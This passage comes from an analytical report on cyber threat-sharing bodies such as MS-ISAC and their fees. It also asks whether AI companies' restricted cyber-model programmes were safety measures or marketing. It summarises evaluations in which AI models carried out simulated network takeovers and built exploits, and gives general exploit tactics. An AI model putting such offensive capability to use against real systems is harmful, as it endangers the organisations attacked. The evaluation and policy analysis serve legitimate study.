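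The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, replaced the money with membership fees, which it lists in *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. An organisation with an operating budget under $25 million pays up to $1,495 a year, while one with a budget over $1 billion pays $29,995. A state can instead buy membership for every public body within its borders, which costs $175,000 for a state with fewer than one million people and $850,000 for one with 15 to 25 million.

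MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day it lost its federal funding. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. All 56 states and territories had belonged, but only 21 states and two territories remained.

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost what its technology agency called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky left because it decided membership was not worth the money. Colorado and Michigan also left. Virginia was reducing its agreement, and Connecticut had found the money but was unsure whether it could keep paying.

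No published breakdown shows whether small governments left at a higher rate than large ones. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties thought the fees were a problem for both, because larger counties have more money but also more to spend it on.

The fall in membership reflects more than price. Members had little notice of the fees, which arrived after some states had passed their budgets, and they were paying for a reduced service because MS-ISAC was also cutting staff. Protection may also have fallen by less than the 70% drop in membership. MS-ISAC began by removing non-payers that used few of its services, which suggests that some free members had been getting little from it.

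The amount of data MS-ISAC collects fell much less than its membership. In June, MS-ISAC was still receiving information from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Most of the organisations that left had apparently contributed little data. But the June figures may overstate how much data MS-ISAC will receive in future. Members who already had federally funded protection for their devices could keep it until 30 September 2026, and the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* did not guarantee it after that.

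The Center also claims that paid memberships cover close to 28,000 organisations, well above the old peak of just over 19,000. That figure includes every organisation eligible under a state's membership, whether or not it has signed up. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 2,895 had joined this way, or about one in ten. The figures may come from different months, but the gap is so large that many public bodies whose state had paid must not have enrolled.

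### Why charge for something cheap to copy?

Sending an alert to one more town costs almost nothing. If the alert would save the town $500 a year but membership costs $1,495, the town won't join, though both the town and the organization would be better off if it joined for, say, $100. Economists call this a deadweight loss, a benefit nobody receives because the price is higher than the cost of serving one more user.

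Charging each member only the cost of an extra copy would not pay for the analysts, though. The Center spent roughly $1 million a month subsidising MS-ISAC in 2025. If members had to cover a fixed bill of $12 million a year, each would owe about $646 with 18,574 members, or about $2,136 with 5,618. Each departure would raise the fee for those who remain, which may drive out more of them. Federal funding avoided this problem because it did not depend on how many towns joined.

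Fees also do little to persuade members to contribute. Suppose a bank spends $2,000 of staff and lawyers' time writing up an attack, and the warning saves each of 500 other members $50. The other members gain $25,000, but the bank loses $2,000. It does better by not sharing and reading everyone else's warnings.

The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). Each firm in the model chooses how much to spend on security and benefits from part of what other firms learn. Sharing leads every firm to spend less, but security can still improve because firms no longer pay to learn the same things separately. However, each firm gains by taking information and withholding its own, so without some reward for sharing, the arrangement breaks down and firms spend too little on security. The model leaves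 out other reasons real firms share, such as keeping their colleagues' goodwill or protecting a supplier they depend on.

A flat membership fee does not solve this problem, since members who share nothing pay the same as those who share a lot. FS-ISAC offers one small reward by considering how actively people share when it chooses members for its regional threat committees. It also makes sharing less risky by removing the contributor's name. Regulators cannot use its channels to supervise banks, so a bank can tell its competitors about a break-in without also telling its examiner.

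This secrecy is a good argument for a closed group, because a bank would probably reveal less if anyone could read its reports. It's a weaker argument for a high fee. FS-ISAC's confidentiality rules would work equally well if membership were free, and MS-ISAC restricted membership to public bodies when it charged nothing. A larger group leaks more easily, but the poorer organisations that a fee keeps out are not necessarily the careless ones.

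### What do members really pay?

The next table applies real membership fees to invented organisations. We assume each organisation spends 0.3% of its revenue or operating budget on security.

| Organisation | Revenue or operating budget | Assumed security budget | Annual fee | Fee as a share of security budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospital, Health-ISAC | $20 million | $60,000 | $2,400 | 4% |
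| Hospital chain, Health-ISAC | $20 billion | $60 million | $45,000 | 0.08% |
| Small town, MS-ISAC | $10 million | $30,000 | $1,495 | 5% |
| Large county, MS-ISAC | $2 billion | $6 million | $29,995 | 0.5% |

The membership fee takes 4% of the small hospital's security budget, about 50 times the share it takes of the chain's. The fee could still be good value if one alert prevents a ransomware attack.

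Staff time may cost the hospital more than the fee. If an employee earning $50 an hour spends three hours a week on alerts, that work costs $7,800 a year, more than three times the fee. The chain might need no more time to read the same alerts, and it can use them to protect a thousand times as much revenue. Staff time may also explain why so many local bodies have not enrolled when their state pays the fee, since a town with no security staff has nobody to read the alerts.

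### Who pays for those who can't?

ISACs already charge on sliding scales, but these give the smallest members only limited help because everyone in the lowest band usually pays the same. Some ISACs also offer discounts. Health-ISAC has special rates for non-profits and medical schools, and under an older fee schedule, non-profits paid half price. The Australian body CI-ISAC takes 15% to 30% off for non-profits and public health organisations, but it plans to raise its lowest fee from $1,500 in 2026 to $2,500 in 2027.

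Sponsored places can remove the fee. MS-ISAC lets its smallest members apply for a free first year if they can't afford to pay. In June, 254 of the 1,592 members in this group had free or discounted places. The Center would not tell Cybersecurity Dive how long its subsidies would last.

Statewide purchases reach many more bodies. Texas bought membership for more than 6,000, and Kansas bought it for its cities, counties and school districts. The Center puts the cost at $400 to $900 for each body covered, much less than buying separately. But if only one in ten enrols, the state pays $4,000 to $9,000 for each body that takes part. These purchases also need funding in each new budget. Kansas's membership ran until September 2026 and Texas's until November, so both states have since had to decide whether to renew.

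A third remedy is to give information away after a delay. MS-ISAC usually publishes its security advisories within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and its analysts' reports after about two weeks. A delay has some security value, because attackers who see a public warning may change tools, but it also gives governments a reason to pay for earlier access.

A two-week wait for a report on long-term trends does little harm, but a three-day wait for a warning about a flaw that criminals are already exploiting could be disastrous. MS-ISAC's free feed of technical clues contains only clues from public sources and those that members are no longer actively seeing, so it is weakest on current attacks, where a town most needs help.

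Automatic services may help small organisations more than free alerts, which someone has to read. MS-ISAC membership includes a tool that blocks connections to known malicious websites, so a town benefits even if nobody there reads the alerts. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reported that the Center started a pilot with OpenAI in September in which state and local bodies will use AI to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. The pilot could bring AI tools to towns that would never apply for them alone, though those towns would still need someone to fix the vulnerabilities.

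Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore federal funding for MS-ISAC. The funding would remove the price barrier, but a later government can withdraw it at short notice, as happened in 2025.

### The proposed AI-ISAC and the threat-sharing law

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure. There is no clear sign that it has opened. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September 2026 survey of new initiatives, covers Gold Eagle and several private and state programmes but does not mention an AI-ISAC.

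Others have proposed similar bodies. Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an industry group associated with NVIDIA had announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Gold Eagle already handles reports of software flaws, but these differ from information about who is attacking and how.

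Any such body in the United States would benefit from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Besides its antitrust protection, the act shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action over threat information they share. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved its expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), and the act was still in force at the start of that month.

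*AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal of the law. They hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

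If the act lapses again, companies can still share threat information, but they will have to rely on contracts and other laws for protection. A large bank can ask its own lawyers whether a report is safe to send, but a rural hospital that has just discovered an attack may have to pay for that advice and may decide to tell nobody.

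## Are defender programmes marketing or regulatory positioning?

An ISAC charges fees because it has analysts to pay. Critics suspect that AI companies restrict their cyber models for less respectable reasons.

Sam Altman made one of the best-known accusations of marketing on the Core Memory podcast in April 2026. He compared the launch of Mythos Preview to building a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear-based marketing was probably the best way to justify it. He accepted that some of the safety concerns were real.

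Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and his figure reverses who paid. The $100 million was free usage that Anthropic gave to Glasswing's participants, though they had to pay once it ran out. Still, he was expressing a common suspicion, which combines four separate claims:

- Anthropic overstated what Mythos Preview could do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, collected evidence for this view, and the computer scientist Cal Newport developed it.
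- Anthropic limited access because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. White House officials raised the shortage in the spring, though as a reason not to expand the programme.
- Anthropic used scarcity to sell its products, as Altman alleged.
- Anthropic used warnings of danger to shape regulation. David Sacks made this charge in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser.

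### Was Mythos Preview as capable as Anthropic said?

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argued that this was steady progress presented as a shock. Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark Mythos Preview scored 83.1% to Opus 4.6's 66.6%. Newport called the difference incremental, but it means the new model failed about half as many tasks.

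Newport drew on a Substack post in which Marcus gathered sceptical reactions from security researchers. One of them, Philo Groves, pointed out that the attack on Firefox worked only with common security features switched off, and that it built on earlier discoveries by Opus. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview's rate of complete success fell from 72% to 4.4% when researchers removed the two bugs it had relied on most. Its 181 Firefox exploits are therefore poor evidence of how it would do against a fully protected browser.

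Britain's AI Security Institute had already published a check of Anthropic's claims, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, when Neowin wrote in April that there was still no independent way to check them. In the simpler of the institute's two kinds of test, a model has to break into a target to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

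The other kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from scouting to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview's three takeovers against the other model's none could be luck. If the two models were equally good, all three successes in 20 attempts would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Later results make luck less likely. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls that no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

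In February, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend, so the jump was real but not unique to Anthropic.

AISI's test networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The evaluation is better evidence that the model can break into deliberately weakened systems than that it can find unknown flaws in well-tested software, although Willison (2026) wrote that it supported Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities.

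Maintainers have more direct experience of the second skill, and their accounts are mixed. Mozilla's jump in fixes is impressive, although it may also have searched harder the second time. But most of the curl reports that Stenberg analysed did not describe vulnerabilities.

### What does a small model's success show?

If much cheaper models could find the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview would protect little. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He gave small, cheap models the faulty code behind vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was harder. One small model identified the full chain of errors and produced nearly the same fix as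 the maintainers, but another classified the code as robust.

Fort isolated the faulty code before giving it to the models, and he often added hints about what to look for. Success under these conditions shows that a model can recognise a flaw when someone points to it, but not that it could find the flaw among the thousands of functions in an operating system. The result also means little unless the same model reports no flaw when the code is sound.

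A reader named Chase Brower checked this by giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and only one is faulty. A model that always flags faulty code, but also flags two-thirds of sound code, would report the real flaw along with almost 6,700 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary code than for repaired functions, which closely resemble the faulty ones. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to distinguishing a needle from a single straw.

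One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in all six of its runs. This is promising but far from conclusive, because a model that wrongly flags half of all sound code would still judge three repaired examples correctly one time in eight.

Fort replies that cheap models can scan everything, with well-designed software and experts to sort out their mistakes. Anthropic's system already does some of this sorting automatically by checking whether a suspected flaw crashes the program. But a person or model has to write an input that triggers the crash, which is a step towards building an exploit.

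Fort concedes that Mythos Preview probably had a real lead in building exploits. Its attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes but had room for only about 304, so the model split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test. The Decoder covered his work alongside a second replication and noted that both left open the possibility that Mythos might be better at building exploits.

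Compared with the replication, AISLE's ordinary work is stronger evidence that a skilled team did not need Mythos to find serious flaws in heavily examined code. Its system, which uses a range of models, found all 12 of the flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Newport's article counts one experiment twice, which makes the evidence against Anthropic look broader than it is. He cited a report from the chief executive of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and then presented Fort's experiment as a further finding. As a reader pointed out, the chief executive was quoting Fort's experiment.

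The charge that Anthropic exaggerated is partly right. Other systems could already find many such software flaws, and some of Anthropic's Firefox results depended on favourable conditions. But AISI confirmed a large improvement in the model's ability to carry out attacks, and that ability was the main reason to restrict it.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

If Anthropic rationed its most expensive model because it didn't have enough chips, access should have widened when it gained capacity or built a cheaper model. The limits should also have applied to every kind of use, since a question about tax law needs computing power just as a question about exploits does.

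Anthropic needed more capacity. It agreed to rent computing power for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $15 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in April, which Fortune (2026) reported as $30 billion.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone at 40% of Mythos Preview's price. If the lower price reflected a lower running cost, the shortage explanation predicts this release. But Anthropic kept restricting cyber work, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. A shortage may help explain the nine weeks between April and June, but not a filter that applies only to certain subjects.

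### Did scarcity help to sell?

A company using scarcity as a sales technique might give free samples before charging, time its announcements to attract investors, and relax its restrictions when they annoy customers. Anthropic did things consistent with all three, though there are also innocent explanations.

The $100 million was little more than one day's revenue for Anthropic at April's rate. It went to organisations including some of the world's largest technology buyers, which then had to pay for further use. This was a cheap way to win customers, as well as a way to get software repaired.

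The timing of Glasswing's expansion was also convenient for Anthropic. On 1 June, the company announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for an initial public offering. It added about 150 organisations to Glasswing the next day, as LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* noted. But the White House had rejected an earlier expansion, so Anthropic did not fully control the date.

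In early September, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described this as commercially friendly at a time when OpenAI was sounding more sober about safety. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the reductions come from looser rules or from a filter that makes fewer mistakes.

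Anthropic probably lost revenue by keeping its best model from most paying customers for nine weeks. If a general release would have raised revenue by 10% from April's rate, the delay cost about $520 million, or five times the value of the credits. But if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve more customers, it could not have earned most of that money. A chip shortage would therefore make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to sacrifice revenue.

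Anthropic's rule on storing Fable customers' conversations is better evidence of such willingness, because it made an existing product less attractive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the rule among several reasons for weaker growth in the third quarter, when revenue still rose 45% to $16.8 billion. Anthropic later offered exemptions from the rule, which suggests that its willingness had a limit.

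Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the prospectus's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In that section, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of people using its models to create malware and attack infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

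Companies have a legal reason to list risks in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over serious omissions, so listing them is not necessarily fear-based marketing aimed at investors. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic did not expect fear to attract shareholders. Fear might still persuade corporate security chiefs, who buy protection against attacks.

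Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has responded to the related criticism that warnings from people like him turned the public against AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he agreed that the public's negative view was a big problem but blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments. He also doubted that a glossy, upbeat campaign would fix it. His answer is consistent with the warnings being sincere, but it doesn't rule out that they also helped sales.

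Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to put safety before profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so new investors would struggle to force the release of a profitable but dangerous model, though the structure does not guarantee that Anthropic would withhold one.

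### OpenAI's own restrictions

Some researchers had similarly accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake text. Amodei was working at OpenAI at the time, as Fortune noted. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

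The episode is a reason to be sceptical when a company calls its own product dangerous. AI companies also learned from it that withholding a model attracts attention. But in 2019 OpenAI was predicting how people would behave, which nobody could test in advance. AISI, an outside body, was able to test whether Mythos Preview could take over a network.

Altman's criticism also fits poorly with OpenAI's behaviour. When he made it, OpenAI was already limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders. Soon afterwards it launched GPT-5.5-Cyber for the federal government and "critical cyber defenders", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*. OpenAI told the publication that it preferred "responsible, trusted access" to restricting advanced capabilities to a very small group.

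OpenAI's wider programme was far more open than Anthropic's Glasswing, but both companies reserved their most permissive models for defenders they chose. OpenAI may have done so because it saw the same danger, or because it noticed how well exclusivity worked for Anthropic.

### Did the warnings shape regulation?

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Six months before Mythos Preview, Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting this through fear-mongering. His post on X was a response to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. 404 Media observed that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would agree that such warnings are self-serving, since they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful.

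If Sacks was right, we would expect Anthropic to favour rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Its record is mixed. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024 and endorsed the much weaker SB 53 the next year, which suggests a preference for light regulation. But after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He also said that Anthropic supported SB 53 only once it exempted all but the biggest developers. Because that exemption spares start-ups but not Anthropic, the law would be a poor way to suppress new competitors.

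Anthropic has also tried to write rules itself. Lansing relays an October 2026 Politico report that the company had been quietly promoting a federal bill to let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Such a law could stop Anthropic's own releases, but a company that writes the first draft can influence which dangers count and how officials measure them.

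Anthropic's position on open-weight models fits the capture theory better, because these models are cheaper competitors to its own. In July 2026, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open models, but Anthropic did not. Amodei insisted that the company had never called for a ban and described less capable open models as "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. Chip controls would slow Chinese rivals such as Z.ai, but they could also slow Chinese military projects, so the policy has a plausible security purpose as well as a commercial benefit.

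If Anthropic wanted favourable treatment, it has had little success. The June export order applied to its two newest models, and the August framework does not cover the open models that Anthropic competes with. In February, during the dispute over military uses of Claude, the president said he was directing federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that in August Anthropic largely won a case about the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label, but that it lost before a divided appeals panel in September and asked for a rehearing.

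Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that the export controls might return and that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It also said that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less open competitors faced, but it expects to keep campaigning.

These setbacks do not prove that Anthropic had no such aim, since it may have tried and failed. But they make the theory less convincing as a complete explanation, because officials who believe a company's warnings may restrict that company first.

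### Why motive does not settle the matter

A programme can serve both safety and sales because the two aims often favour the same partners. Microsoft was a good choice for safety because so many devices run its software, and a good commercial choice because it buys and resells a lot of AI. We can therefore infer almost nothing about Anthropic's motive from Microsoft's inclusion.

Decisions that help one aim at the expense of the other are more informative. Helping volunteer maintainers, for example, serves safety but is unlikely to lead to sales. Anthropic's April donations to open-source security organisations were worth only 4% of the credits it committed, which were mostly for larger partners. This suggests that commercial relationships mattered, although partners could also use their credits to scan open-source code.

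A programme's motive doesn't determine whether it helps or harms. Firefox's users benefit from Mozilla's fixes whether Anthropic shared its model out of concern or for publicity, and a sincere programme can still do harm if it leaks the model or sends volunteers more reports than they can handle.

Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do when safety becomes expensive. If Anthropic restricts its models mainly to attract customers, it will probably loosen the restrictions when a rival offers more. If it restricts them mainly for safety, it should accept some lost sales. The stock-market listing makes those losses harder to accept, because public shareholders can now see each quarter's results.

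### Which disclosures would help?

Anthropic could publish evidence that would help outsiders choose between these explanations. OpenAI could do the same for its own restricted models.

| Claim | What to publish | What would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | False alarm rates on whole programs, with rival models given the same tools and budget | Cheaper models find and exploit nearly as many flaws |
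| Too little computing power | Spare capacity in April and the cost of running Mythos Preview | Anthropic could not have served the public even if it had judged the model safe |
| Scarcity as a sales technique | How it chose partners, and what they spent before and after joining | Expected sales outweighed a partner's importance to security |
| Warnings used to shape rules | Draft bills and briefings to officials that mention the model | Officials heard stronger claims than the tests supported |

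Records from before the launch would be the most useful, because a company can adapt later explanations to what happened. An outside tester such as AISI should compare the models and publish the results, ideally before the developer's announcement. Anthropic could let an auditor examine its partners' spending without revealing each contract.

Regulators may see some of the evidence before the public does. The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI already includes questions about marketing, and the agency can demand internal documents that neither company would publish voluntarily.
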